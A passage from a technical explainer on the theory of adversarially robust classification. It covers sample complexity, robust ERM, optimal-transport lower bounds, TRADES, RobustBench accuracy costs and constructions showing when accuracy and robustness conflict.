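# The accuracy–robustness trade-off, and why learning against an adversary calls for richer hypothesis classes and often more data

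## What does it mean to learn against an adversary who chooses the distribution?

Adversarially robust learning deals with classifiers whose inputs an opponent can influence. Interest in it grew after 2013, when researchers showed that noise too faint for a person to notice could make an image classifier name the wrong object. Others later fooled the vision systems of self-driving cars with small stickers on real traffic signs. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) starts from both cases. Classifiers trained to withstand such tampering often do worse on unaltered inputs, a conflict known as the accuracy–robustness trade-off. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) cites earlier theoretical and empirical work by other researchers that supports the idea of such a conflict. The lost accuracy might come from the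 data distribution itself, from too limited a set of candidate classifiers, or from too few examples. The cause matters because more data cannot remove a loss that the distribution forces on every classifier.

### Ordinary learning, and how many examples it takes

In the standard model, a learner receives m examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution D. Each example is a pair (x, y) of an input and a label, which here is always 0 or 1. The learner outputs a classifier h. Its standard error, err(h; D), is the probability that h(x) ≠ y on a fresh example from D, and its standard accuracy is one minus that.

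Without some restriction, for any learner and any number of examples, there is a distribution on which the learner fails. Theorists therefore fix a hypothesis class H, the set of classifiers that the learner chooses from or is compared against. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, the learner must find a classifier whose error is within ε of the best in H. Leslie Valiant proposed this framework in 1984, and it is called PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". The sample complexity is the number of examples that suffices for every distribution D.

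The number of examples needed depends on how rich the class is. The usual measure of richness is the VC dimension, d_VC, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points to which members of the class can give every possible combination of labels. For example, let H be the class of thresholds on a line, with one classifier h_t for every number t, where h_t outputs 1 when x ≥ t and 0 otherwise. A single point can receive either label, depending on where t is. Two points a < b cannot receive every combination, because no threshold outputs 1 at a and 0 at b, so d_VC is 1. For straight lines that divide a plane in two, d_VC is 3. The VC dimension is different from the input dimension p, the number of coordinates of x, which is 1 on the line, 2 in the plane and several thousand for even a small colour image.

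One can work out the sample complexity of thresholds by hand. Suppose some threshold t* makes no errors. A learner that picks any threshold consistent with its examples errs only on inputs between its choice and t*. If that interval has probability above ε, every example fell outside a region of probability at least ε immediately to the left or right of t*. A single example falls outside such a region with probability at most 1 − ε, so the chance that all m examples fall outside one of the two regions is at most 2(1 − ε)^m, which is below δ once m reaches ln(2/δ)/ε. For an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence, 369 examples are enough.

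The same pattern holds for every class of finite VC dimension. When some member of H is perfect (the "realizable" case), the sample complexity is of order d_VC/ε. When none need be (the "agnostic" case), it is of order d_VC/ε². Both expressions carry a further term for the confidence δ, and matching lower bounds show that no learner can beat them by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The square appears because an imperfect class leaves the learner comparing error rates that are all above zero, and telling a 20% rate from a 21% rate takes thousands of observations, much as it takes thousands of tosses to spot a slightly bent coin. In both cases the obvious method, empirical risk minimisation, which picks the member of H with the fewest errors on the sample, is "essentially optimal", according to Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*.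 (In the realizable case it can fall short by a logarithmic factor, and they credit the first method without that factor to a 2016 paper by Hanneke.)

### Handing the test distribution to an adversary

All of this assumes that the test examples come from the same D as the training examples. Suppose instead that an adversary picks the test distribution Q from a permitted set A, after seeing the classifier. The learner's objective becomes

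min over h in H of max over Q in A of err(h; Q).

Operations researchers have studied objectives of this form since 1958, when Herbert Scarf asked how much stock a newsvendor should order if he knows only the mean and variance of demand. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) survey the field that grew out of this problem and call A the ambiguity set. The difficulty of learning depends mostly on how large A is. If A contains only D, the objective is ordinary learning again. If A contains every distribution, the adversary can put all the probability on one example that h gets wrong, so any classifier that makes a single mistake has an error of 100%. Three sets between these extremes recur in the literature on robust learning.

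The most studied adversary replaces each test input x with some z from a perturbation set U(x) and keeps the label the same. For images, U(x) usually contains every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most a small amount ρ. The text under the next heading explains why perturbing individual inputs amounts to choosing a distribution.

A different adversary picks one of k known populations D_1, …, D_k, for instance the patients of k hospitals. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, describe the problem as a game between a learner who selects a hypothesis and an adversary who selects a mixture of the populations. Mixing does not help the adversary against a fixed classifier, because the error on a mixture is a weighted average of the errors on the separate populations and cannot exceed the largest. Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity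 of multi-distribution learning*, gives fairness as one use, where the populations are groups that differ in a protected attribute and the learner has to serve the worst-off group as well as it can. This can lower overall accuracy. Suppose 90% of people belong to one group and 10% to another. One classifier errs on 2% of the large group and 30% of the small one, so its overall error is 4.8%. A second classifier errs on 8% of each. The second is better under the min-max objective, because its worst-group error is 8% rather than 30%, but its overall accuracy is 3.2 points lower.

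The third adversary can only reweight examples, so Q contains the same inputs as D but some are more frequent. The ambiguity set is then typically a ball around D in what Kuhn and colleagues call a φ-divergence, a family of measures of how far two distributions differ in the probabilities they assign. A simple version caps the reweighting, so that no example becomes more than c times as likely as before. The adversary does best by multiplying the weight of every misclassified example by c, which turns a standard error of 5% into 10% when c = 2. The worst-case error is c times the standard error, up to a ceiling of 100%, so the classifier with the lowest standard error also has the lowest worst-case error, and this kind of robustness doesn't reduce accuracy. (This argument counts errors. A training method that minimises a smoother loss can produce a different classifier.) The two-group example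 had a trade-off because the adversary had to move whole groups together, and the two classifiers spread their errors differently over the groups.

### Why moving the inputs amounts to moving the distribution

When an adversary replaces each input x drawn from D with a nearby z, the perturbed inputs follow another distribution, Q, formed by moving the probability mass of D short distances. Each way of perturbing inputs therefore determines a Q.

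The converse needs a notion of distance between distributions. The ∞-Wasserstein distance between D and Q is the smallest r for which D's probability mass can be rearranged into Q without moving any of it farther than r. Suppose the adversary may choose any Q within distance r of D, with the mass rearranged separately for each label so that labels stay correct. An adversary who sees inputs one at a time can produce the same Q by sending each input x where the rearrangement sends the mass at x, which is never farther than r. If the rearrangement splits that mass, the adversary picks a destination at random in the right proportions. Pydi and Jog formalize this argument and prove that, when U(x) is a ball of radius r, the worst expected loss over perturbed inputs equals the worst expected loss over distributions in the ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius r, for every classifier. A lemma in *Adversarial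 Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) gives the same equality for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values.

Other Wasserstein distances limit only an average of the distances that grains of probability travel, so a single grain can go far. This makes the adversary at least as strong and sometimes much stronger. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, let the correct label be 1 exactly when x ≥ 0.5, and let the classifier be the threshold at 0.5, which makes no errors on D. An adversary who can shift every input by at most 0.05 pushes the inputs between 0.45 and 0.55 across the threshold, for an error of 10%. If only the average shift is limited to 0.05, the adversary can leave distant inputs in place and move everything within about 0.22 of the threshold across it, for an error of about 45%. The effect is more extreme with losses that can grow without bound. For convex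 losses whose slope is bounded, Kuhn and colleagues show that the adversary approaches the worst case by moving an ever smaller fraction of the probability an ever greater distance. A guarantee against small perturbations is therefore weaker than a guarantee against every distribution that is close on average.

### Robust error, and the learners that try to reduce it

The robust error of a classifier h is the probability, over a fresh example (x, y) from D, that h(z) ≠ y for at least one input z in U(x). Robust accuracy is one minus robust error. If U(x) contains only x, robust error equals standard error. In practice U(x) contains x and other inputs, so robust error is at least as large as standard error. For the threshold at 0.5 just described, with shifts of up to 0.05, the standard error is 0 and the robust error is 10%.

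The learner here knows U and receives clean training examples from D, and the adversary perturbs inputs only at test time. Montasser stresses that this differs from data poisoning, where an adversary corrupts the training set. Data poisoning has its own theory, and a classifier that resists perturbed test inputs may have no defence against it.

The natural learning rule is robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM), which chooses the classifier in H with the fewest robust errors on the training set. A classifier makes a robust error on an example if it misclassifies any z in the example's perturbation set. Nobody can carry out this minimisation exactly for a neural network. The standard practical substitute is adversarial training, which searches for a perturbation of each training example that increases the network's loss, then adjusts the network to classify the perturbed example correctly.

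RERM is justified whenever the robust error on the sample is close to the true robust error for every h in H simultaneously. Making the two agree to within ε takes on the order of v/ε² examples, where v is the VC dimension of a different class, which contains, for each h in H, the function that records whether an example is a robust error for h. If each input has at most k perturbations, v is at most on the order of d_VC · log k. Montasser gives a short proof. A sample of m examples with k perturbations each contains mk points, which a class of VC dimension d_VC can label in at most about (mk)^d_VC ways. Producing all 2^m patterns of robust error would take at least 2^m labellings. This is impossible once m is much larger than d_VC · log k. When perturbation sets are infinite, as balls are, no such bound holds in general, and v can exceed d_VC by any amount.

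RERM is a proper learner, meaning that it always outputs a member of H. An improper learner may output something else, such as a majority vote over several members or a random choice among them, though its error is still compared with that of the best single member. The distinction hardly matters in ordinary PAC learning, but it does matter when learning against perturbations. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved in September 2026 that robust learning needs no more examples than the classical orders d_VC/ε and d_VC/ε², but only for an improper learner.

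Votes also involve the dual VC dimension d*, which is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and hypotheses swapped. It is the largest number of hypotheses whose outputs can take every combination as the input varies. For two thresholds s < t, no input makes h_t output 1 and h_s output 0, so d* is also 1 for thresholds. In general, d* is at most 2^(d_VC+1) − 1. It is exponentially larger than d_VC for some classes, but for linear classifiers and some neural networks the two are equal or at least polynomially related.

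### The parts of a robust error

Write R(h) for the robust error of h, R* for the lowest robust error that any classifier whatever can reach on D, and R_H for the lowest within H. For the classifier ĥ that a learner outputs,

R(ĥ) = R* + (R_H − R*) + (R(ĥ) − R_H).

This is plain bookkeeping, since R* and R_H cancel. Its use is that each part responds to a different remedy.

The first part, R*, is the robust floor. It depends only on D and U, and Pydi and Jog describe the amount it adds to ordinary error as an increase that no algorithm can mitigate. In the uniform example, the floor is exactly 10%. Each input x between 0.4 and 0.5 has label 0 and can be paired with x + 0.1, which has label 1. The adversary can move both to the midpoint, x + 0.05. A classifier gives the midpoint only one label, so it fails on at least one input in the pair. The pairs cover a fifth of all inputs, so every classifier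 has a robust error of at least 10%, and the threshold at 0.5 has exactly that error.

The approximation gap, R_H − R*, is the amount by which the risk of the best function in H exceeds the floor R*. Adding functions to H can shrink this gap but never widen it, because the original best function is still in the class.

The remaining term, R(ĥ) − R_H, is the estimation gap, the error added by learning from a finite sample. Enlarging the class usually raises it. Solving the agnostic rate for the gap gives roughly the square root of d_VC/m after m examples. With 100,000 examples, that is about 1% for a class of VC dimension 10 and 10% for one of VC dimension 1,000, ignoring constants. These figures are worst cases over all distributions, so a larger class does not always raise the gap, because it can be easy to learn on a particular distribution.

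A proper learner's estimation gap cannot be negative, because no member of H does better than R_H. An improper learner's can be. Suppose there are three equally likely inputs, all labeled 1, and the adversary cannot alter them. H consists of three hypotheses, each wrong on only one input, a different one for each, so the best member of H has an error of one third. A majority vote of all three in effect uses a richer class than H, and it is right on every input. Its estimation gap is therefore minus one third, which exactly offsets the approximation gap of one third.

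### Three ways to lose accuracy

The three parts add up to robust error, but the trade-off concerns standard accuracy, which can stay high even when robust error is high. In the uniform example, the floor on robust error is 10%, yet the threshold that attains it labels every unaltered input correctly. Standard accuracy suffers only when minimizing robust error leads to a classifier that ordinary training would not have chosen. This can happen for reasons related to each of the three parts.

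The data distribution can itself force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Suppose 60% of inputs sit at 0 with label 0 and 40% at 1 with label 1, and the adversary can move an input by up to 1. A classifier that labels both correctly has a robust error of 100%, because the adversary can move each input to the other's position. The best robust error is 40%, and to reach it a classifier must answer 0 everywhere from −1 to 1, which mislabels every input at 1. It loses 40 points of standard accuracy, and neither more data nor a larger hypothesis class would recover them. If the adversary can move inputs by only 0.6, the perturbation sets still overlap and the best robust error is still 40%, but a threshold at 0.7 achieves it with perfect standard accuracy. In this example, then, the trade-off arises only when the adversary can move an input to the position of one with the other label.

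A hypothesis class that is too small can make accuracy and robustness appear to conflict even when the data allow both. Suppose the two inputs stay the same but the adversary's reach is cut to 0.3, so that the lowest robust error any classifier can achieve is zero. Suppose also that H contains just two classifiers, the threshold at 0.1 and the constant answer 0. The threshold has perfect standard accuracy, but the adversary can push inputs at 0 across it, for a robust error of 60%. The constant answer has standard and robust errors of 40%, so RERM with unlimited data picks it and loses 40 points of accuracy. Adding the threshold at 0.5 to the class brings both errors to zero.

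Or the sample may be too small. Suppose H has two classifiers. The first has no standard error but a robust error of 20%. The second has a standard error and a robust error of 25%, and its errors fall on different inputs from the first's. With unlimited data, RERM picks the first and loses no standard accuracy. With 20 examples, an ordinary learner that counts standard errors has only a 0.3% chance (0.75^20) of not seeing the second classifier fail. RERM has to tell 20% from 25%, so it prefers the second classifier roughly three times in ten, losing 25 points of standard accuracy. It needs about a thousand examples to bring that chance below 1%. The ordinary problem is realizable here and the robust problem is agnostic, so with the same data and class, the ordinary problem follows the 1/ε rate and the robust problem follows the 1/ε² rate.

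## How much accuracy does robustness cost, and would the cost remain with unlimited data?

The accuracy lost to robustness is the difference between a robust classifier's standard accuracy and that of an ordinary classifier of the same design. Papers on robust classifiers rarely report the ordinary classifier's accuracy. In the July 2026 preprint *VanillaBench*, Bunzel looked up this figure for the ordinary counterparts of 186 image classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks.

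### The measured cost

The leaderboard's four tracks differ in their images and in how the adversary may change them. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. In three tracks, the adversary may change each pixel value by at most 8/255 or 4/255 of the brightness range, depending on the track. In the fourth, the limit applies to the image as a whole, and the squared changes may sum to at most 0.25 when pixel values range from 0 to 1. The last two columns below show how many percentage points lower robust models score on average than ordinary ones in standard accuracy.

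| Images and permitted change | Robust models | Mean standard accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Points lost, all matches | Points lost, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, whole-image budget | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 | 13.96 |
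| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 | 8.52 |

The gap varies widely around these averages. One CIFAR-100 model is 34.5 points less accurate than its ordinary counterpart, while a few models elsewhere match theirs or beat them by at most 0.4 points. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the per-pixel limit has a standard accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model of any design has a standard accuracy of 99.5%.

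These figures are rough. For 94 of the 184 models that Bunzel could match, nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact architecture, so he used the accuracy of a related architecture. He took the ordinary accuracies from papers and code repositories and did not retrain the networks under a common protocol. Two of the choices probably make the accuracy loss look smaller than it is. About a quarter of the robust models in the largest track were trained on extra data, and the ImageNet baselines use an older training recipe than the best available. The leaderboard entries also stop in 2024. The preprint contains some errors too. For example, a figure caption gives 64% as the highest standard accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model, although the tables put the average at 87.49%.

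*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) avoids the matching problem with a controlled experiment that trained one network design on CIFAR-10 several times and varied the size of the perturbations. Ordinary training gave a standard accuracy of 92.2%. Adversarial training against changes of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 gave 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6%, while robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from zero to 41.9%. When half of each training batch was unaltered images, standard accuracy rose to 84.7% and robust accuracy fell to 37.6%.

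### TRADES, and how to choose a point on the trade-off

A classifier can make a robust error on an example in two ways. Either it mislabels the unaltered input, or it labels that input correctly but the adversary can push the input across the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the probability of the latter the boundary error, so that

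robust error = standard error + boundary error.

Their training method, TRADES, has a loss with one term for each error. Neither term can simply count mistakes, because a tiny change to a network's parameters usually leaves the count unchanged and so gives no direction for improvement. TRADES uses smooth substitutes:

loss(output at x, y) + (1/λ) · max over z in U(x) of loss(output at x, output at z).

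The left term is the ordinary training loss. The right term measures how far the adversary can move the network's output from its output at x, and does not use the label. To find z, the method adds a little random noise to x, because the difference has zero slope at x, and then takes about ten small steps that increase the difference. Training then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the sum of the two terms. Plain adversarial training instead compares the output at z with y, and has no weight for balancing two terms.

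The weight 1/λ sets how heavily training penalizes boundary errors. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.031 (about 8/255), Zhang and colleagues trained a moderate-sized network at ten weights. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered standard accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0% and raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7%. Raising it further to 5 lowered standard accuracy by another 5.3 points but raised robust accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, standard accuracy fell by a quarter of a point across the full range of weights, while robust accuracy rose by 4.6 points. The robust accuracies are upper limits because they measure how often one particular attack failed, and a better attack might have succeeded.

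These curves describe particular networks. At a weight of 1, a larger network reached 88.6% standard and 49.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, both higher than the moderate network's. The equation for robust error also doesn't imply that its two parts must conflict, since a classifier could in principle have no errors of either kind.

### A distribution on which the conflict is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution on which accuracy and robustness conflict no matter how much data the learner has. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The feature x₁ equals y with probability q ≥ 1/2 and −y otherwise. Each of the other p − 1 features is Gaussian with variance 1 and mean ηy, where η is small.

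With q = 0.95, η = 0.03 and 10,000 weak features, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. An ordinary learner will therefore rely on the average.

An adversary that can change every feature by up to 2η (0.06 here) can subtract 2ηy from each weak feature. This moves the feature's mean from ηy to −ηy, so it has exactly the distribution it would have under the opposite label. The sign of the weak features' average is then wrong 99.87% of the time. The adversary cannot do the same to x₁, because a change of 0.06 does not turn +1 into −1. By the theorem, if the adversary can change each feature by at least 2η, any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δq/(1 − q).

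For the proof, it is enough to consider an adversary who always makes this shift and leaves x₁ alone, since a cleverer one would only lower robust accuracy further. The classifier then meets four kinds of input:

| x₁ | Mean of weak features | Label in ordinary data, with probability | Label after the attack, with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +η | +1, q/2 | −1, (1 − q)/2 |
| −1 | −η | −1, q/2 | +1, (1 − q)/2 |
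| +1 | −η | −1, (1 − q)/2 | +1, q/2 |
| −1 | +η | +1, (1 − q)/2 | −1, q/2 |

Within a row, the inputs follow the same distribution before and after the attack, so the classifier gives each answer equally often in both cases. But the correct label is reversed, so every answer that is right after the attack is wrong in ordinary data. The attack makes a row at most q/(1 − q) times as frequent as before. Robust accuracy is therefore at most q/(1 − q) times the standard error, as the theorem states.

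The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works, so the theorem covers neural networks and votes as well as linear classifiers. It also covers a classifier designed with full knowledge of the distribution, which is why more data cannot help. The same paper proves a separate theorem about the support vector machine, a linear method. With slightly stronger weak features (η of at least 0.04 in the example), ordinary training of this classifier on the whole distribution gives a standard accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%, while adversarial training gives q for both.

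With q = 0.95, the factor q/(1 − q) is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% standard accuracy can have at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is 95%, which the classifier that uses only x₁ reaches. Robustness on this distribution thus lowers standard accuracy by nearly five points.

Experiments on images gave some evidence that a shortage of data is not the only reason adversarial training lowers standard accuracy. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on few MNIST digits, adversarial training improved standard accuracy, and it lowered accuracy only as they added examples.

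### Computing the robust floor

The robust floor depends on how much the classes overlap once the adversary has perturbed the inputs. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) gives a formula for two equally likely classes. The floor is M/2, where M is the largest fraction of each class that can be paired off with inputs from the other class so that the perturbation sets of the two inputs in each pair overlap.

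Optimal transport studies how to move one distribution onto another at the lowest average cost. Here, moving an input onto one from the other class costs 0 if their perturbation sets overlap and 1 if they do not. The minimum average cost is 1 − M, or 1 − 2R*. Pydi and Jog later gave a simpler proof of the same result.

The floor cannot be lower than M/2, because every classifier fails on at least one input in each pair, as in the earlier example with uniform inputs. Some classifier also achieves M/2. Suppose there are n images per class, and draw a line between every two images of opposite class whose perturbation sets overlap. By a theorem of König and Egerváry, the largest number of lines with no shared endpoints, which is Mn, equals the smallest number of images that include an endpoint of every line. Allow the classifier to fail on those Mn images, which are a fraction M/2 of the 2n images.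 No lines connect the remaining images, so their perturbation sets don't overlap with those of the opposite class, and a classifier can label all of them correctly.

The formula gives a floor of 5% for the distribution with one strong and many weak features. An adversary whose reach is at least η but below 1 can hide the difference in the weak features but not in x₁, so only inputs with the same x₁ can form pairs. Inputs with x₁ = +1 include 95% of the positive class and 5% of the negative class, so 5% of each class can pair off. Inputs with x₁ = −1 allow another 5%, so M is 10% and the floor is half of that.

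Bhagoji and colleagues applied the formula to 2,000 training images from each of two classes in CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). When they limited the change to each pixel value, the classes were too far apart for the floors to be informative, so they concentrated on limits on the total change to an image. Adversarially trained networks had higher robust error than the floor, and the gap grew as the limit was raised, most of all on CIFAR-10. Pydi and Jog also calculated floors for the training images of four datasets and found values above zero. A floor is meaningful only for a given perturbation size, since it is zero whenever no perturbation sets of opposite classes overlap. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) extends the transport approach with explicit bounds that depend on the geometry of high-dimensional data.

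The uniform example had a positive floor but no loss of standard accuracy. Bhagoji and colleagues worked out when robustness lowers standard accuracy for two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ. Suppose the noise is independent with variance 1 in every feature. If the adversary can move an input up to a fixed straight-line distance in any direction, the set of possible moves has the same round shape as the noise. The same classifier is best for every budget, so robustness requires no loss of standard accuracy, even though the floor rises with the budget.

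If the adversary may instead change each feature by up to ρ, it can erase any feature whose mean is at most ρ. The best ordinary classifier weights feature i by its mean μᵢ, while the best robust classifier weights it by max(μᵢ − ρ, 0), the part of the mean that the adversary can't remove. Suppose one feature has a mean of 2, a hundred others have a mean of 0.2, and ρ is 0.2. The best ordinary classifier uses all the features and has 99.8% standard accuracy and 89.8% robust accuracy. The best robust classifier uses only the strong feature and has 97.7% standard accuracy and 96.4% robust accuracy. Standard accuracy falls by about two points because the shape of the noise doesn't match the shape of the perturbations.

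### Are real images far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that classes of photographs lie too far apart for small perturbations to bridge. If so, these calculations matter little for photographs. For every training image in four collections, they found the closest training image of another class, measuring distance as the largest difference in any pixel value. On CIFAR-10 the smallest distance was 0.212, while perturbations of up to 0.031 can make two images identical only if they are within 0.062 of each other. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class was 0.220.

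The other collections gave similar results: 0.737 compared with a perturbation of 0.1 on MNIST, 0.180 compared with 0.005 on a subset of ImageNet, and 0.094 compared with 0.031 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The SVHN figure excludes three of 73,257 images: two duplicates with different labels and one very noisy image. The ImageNet subset also contained a few duplicates with conflicting labels.

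Yang and colleagues then prove that perfect robustness is possible when classes are separated. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and let a classifier assign each input to the class that contains the nearest possible example. An adversary who moves an input by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier makes no standard or robust errors. They conclude that the trade-off in image classification comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic. They reply that Tsipras and colleagues' theorem relies on Gaussian classes, whose tails overlap, and on perturbations of at least 2η, whereas typical perturbations are small compared with the distances between real classes.

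The weak point is generalizing from a collection of images to the population they came from. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem applies to the population but they measured only a sample, so their conclusion requires the sample to be representative. This is a strong assumption, because the distribution with one strong and many weak features would easily pass the same test.

Suppose a training set contains 50,000 examples from this distribution, with 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03. Two inputs with opposite labels differ on each weak feature by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The chance that all 10,000 differences stay below 4 is less than one in 10²⁰, and the training set has only about 600 million pairs with opposite labels. The closest pair is therefore almost certainly more than 4 apart, while perturbation sets overlap only when inputs are within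 0.12 of each other. That is a margin of more than thirtyfold, compared with about threefold on CIFAR-10, and fresh test examples would be just as far away. Yet the robust floor of the population is 5%, and no classifier can combine 99% standard accuracy with more than 19% robust accuracy. With so many features, any two random inputs will differ a lot on at least one of them, so the distance between the closest pair is a poor measure of how much the classes overlap.

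Floors computed from samples are also biased low. The best classifier for the population has an average robust error of R* on a random sample, and the best classifier for that sample does at least as well on it. The sample's floor is therefore at most R* on average, and in high dimensions it may be zero even when R* is positive.

Human vision is better evidence that the floor for images is low, since people still recognise a photograph after a change of 8/255. But it isn't conclusive either, because Tsipras and colleagues point out that people are less accurate than machine-learning models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. If so, a classifier as robust as a person might have to give up the accuracy those features provide.

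The separation measurements do make it likely that some function labels nearly all of these particular test images correctly under every permitted change. If so, the images themselves do not make the leading CIFAR-10 model's 24.7% robust error unavoidable. A learner may still fail to find such a function from the training images because its hypothesis class is too simple, it has too few examples, or adversarial training only approximates RERM.

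### Which label should a perturbed input have?

In all of these results, an error means that the classifier's answer at the perturbed input z differs from y, the label of the original input x. One could instead compare the answer with the true label of z, which requires a rule c that assigns a true label to every input, including those that never occur in the data. The classifier c then makes no standard or robust errors, whatever the adversary does, so a learner with unlimited data and a class that contains c would face no trade-off.

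In an example from Zhang and colleagues, which of two classifiers is more robust depends on how robust error is defined. Inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the line is divided into stripes of width ρ whose labels alternate between −1 and +1. The adversary can move an input x by ρ to a new point z, which is always enough to reach a stripe with the other label. If z keeps the label of x, a classifier that labels every stripe correctly has a standard error of zero and a robust error of 100%. A classifier that always predicts +1 has 50% for both, so it is more robust. If z instead takes the label of the stripe it lands in, the first classifier has no robust errors, while the constant classifier has a robust error of 100% because the adversary can always place the input in a stripe labelled −1.

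When every input has a definite true label, the original-label definition gives a positive floor on robust error only if the adversary can move some inputs to where the true label differs. Otherwise c would have no robust errors under that definition either. Labels in the example of Tsipras and colleagues are partly random, but one could treat the more probable label at each input as the true one. The adversary's shift of 0.06 usually moves an input to where the opposite label is more probable. A classifier that gives this opposite label would then count as correct, and the loss of nearly five points of accuracy from robustness would disappear.

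The appropriate definition depends on whether the perturbation changes the correct label. Tsipras and colleagues expect small changes to pixel values not to affect people, so the original label remains correct. They also produced images with much larger changes, which they say can alter the class, and keeping the original label for those images would make little sense.

Using the true label at z removes the floor but leaves the other sources of robust error. The adversary now succeeds whenever x lies within ρ of a point the classifier gets wrong. Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and a classifier is wrong only on an interval of width 0.01 in the middle. Its standard error is 1%, but if the adversary can move each input by up to 0.05, its robust error is 11%. A learner that cannot avoid all mistakes may therefore still have to choose between making few of them and keeping them away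 from most inputs.

The two definitions agree whenever the permitted change doesn't alter the true class. Changing each pixel value by up to 8/255 rarely alters what a photograph shows, so the choice of definition cannot explain most of the 7.6 points of accuracy that robust models lose on CIFAR-10.

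## Why can a simple hypothesis class be accurate but not robust?

A proper learner can output only functions in its hypothesis class, so it can't output a function that labels nearly all CIFAR-10 photographs correctly under every permitted change unless the class contains it. Robustness requires more of a class than standard accuracy does, because a robust classifier must give the right answer throughout each perturbation set, not just at one point in it.

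### A line can separate points but not the discs around them

In a constructed example in the plane, positive inputs are at (0, 0.1), (2, 0.1), (4, 0.1) and so on, and negative inputs are at (1, −0.1), (3, −0.1) and so on. There are N inputs, half of them positive and all equally likely. The adversary can move an input by up to 0.4 in any direction, so each perturbation set is a disc of radius 0.4.

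The horizontal line y = 0, with everything above it labelled positive, makes no standard errors. But it passes within 0.1 of every site, so the adversary can push any input across it, and its robust error is 100%. A horizontal line must lie below −0.3 to protect the positive inputs and above 0.3 to protect the negative ones. No horizontal line can do both, so each has a robust error of at least 1/2. The lines that achieve 1/2 lie above or below all the sites and give them all the same label, so RERM over horizontal lines loses 50 percentage points of standard accuracy.

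Tilting the line barely helps, because a straight line that correctly labels the discs around two positive sites also labels the whole segment between them positive, and that segment crosses the disc of every negative site in between. With 100 sites, the best straight line of any slope is robust at 51 of them.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest known site, makes no standard or robust errors in this example. Yang and colleagues' theorem guarantees this because neighbouring sites with opposite labels are about 1.02 apart, more than twice the adversary's reach. The classifier's boundary is a steep zigzag with one straight piece between each pair of neighbouring sites. The robust floor here is zero, and the approximation gap of horizontal lines is 1/2.

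The zigzag takes more data to learn. A learner that uses horizontal lines needs one example of each label to place its line at y = 0, and six random examples include both labels with 97% probability. The nearest-neighbour classifier needs examples from nearly every site. It usually mislabels a site missing from its training data, because the closest site in the data tends to be an adjacent one with the opposite label. The chance that m random examples all miss a given site is about e^(−m/N), so reducing the expected share of missing sites to ε takes about N ln(1/ε) examples, or about 300 for N = 100 and ε = 5%.

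A learner can be robust with far fewer than those 300 examples if its hypothesis class contains the right function. Another classifier rounds the horizontal coordinate to the nearest whole number and answers "positive" if the result is even. It is also fully robust, because a shift of 0.4 never changes the rounded number. If the learner adds this single function to the horizontal lines, RERM will choose it as soon as the sample contains both labels, so six examples are again enough. However, adding the right function requires knowing about the alternating pattern. Nearest neighbour needs more examples because it doesn't rely on that knowledge and would work for any labelling of the sites.

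### A task on which every linear classifier is fragile

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, proves that linear classifiers can be accurate but not robust on inputs with many features. Other researchers had suggested that robust classifiers are hard to learn because they need more examples or more computation. Nakkiran's explanation concerns only which functions the class contains, so it would apply even with unlimited data and training time.

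In the main construction, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of the p features independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the sum.

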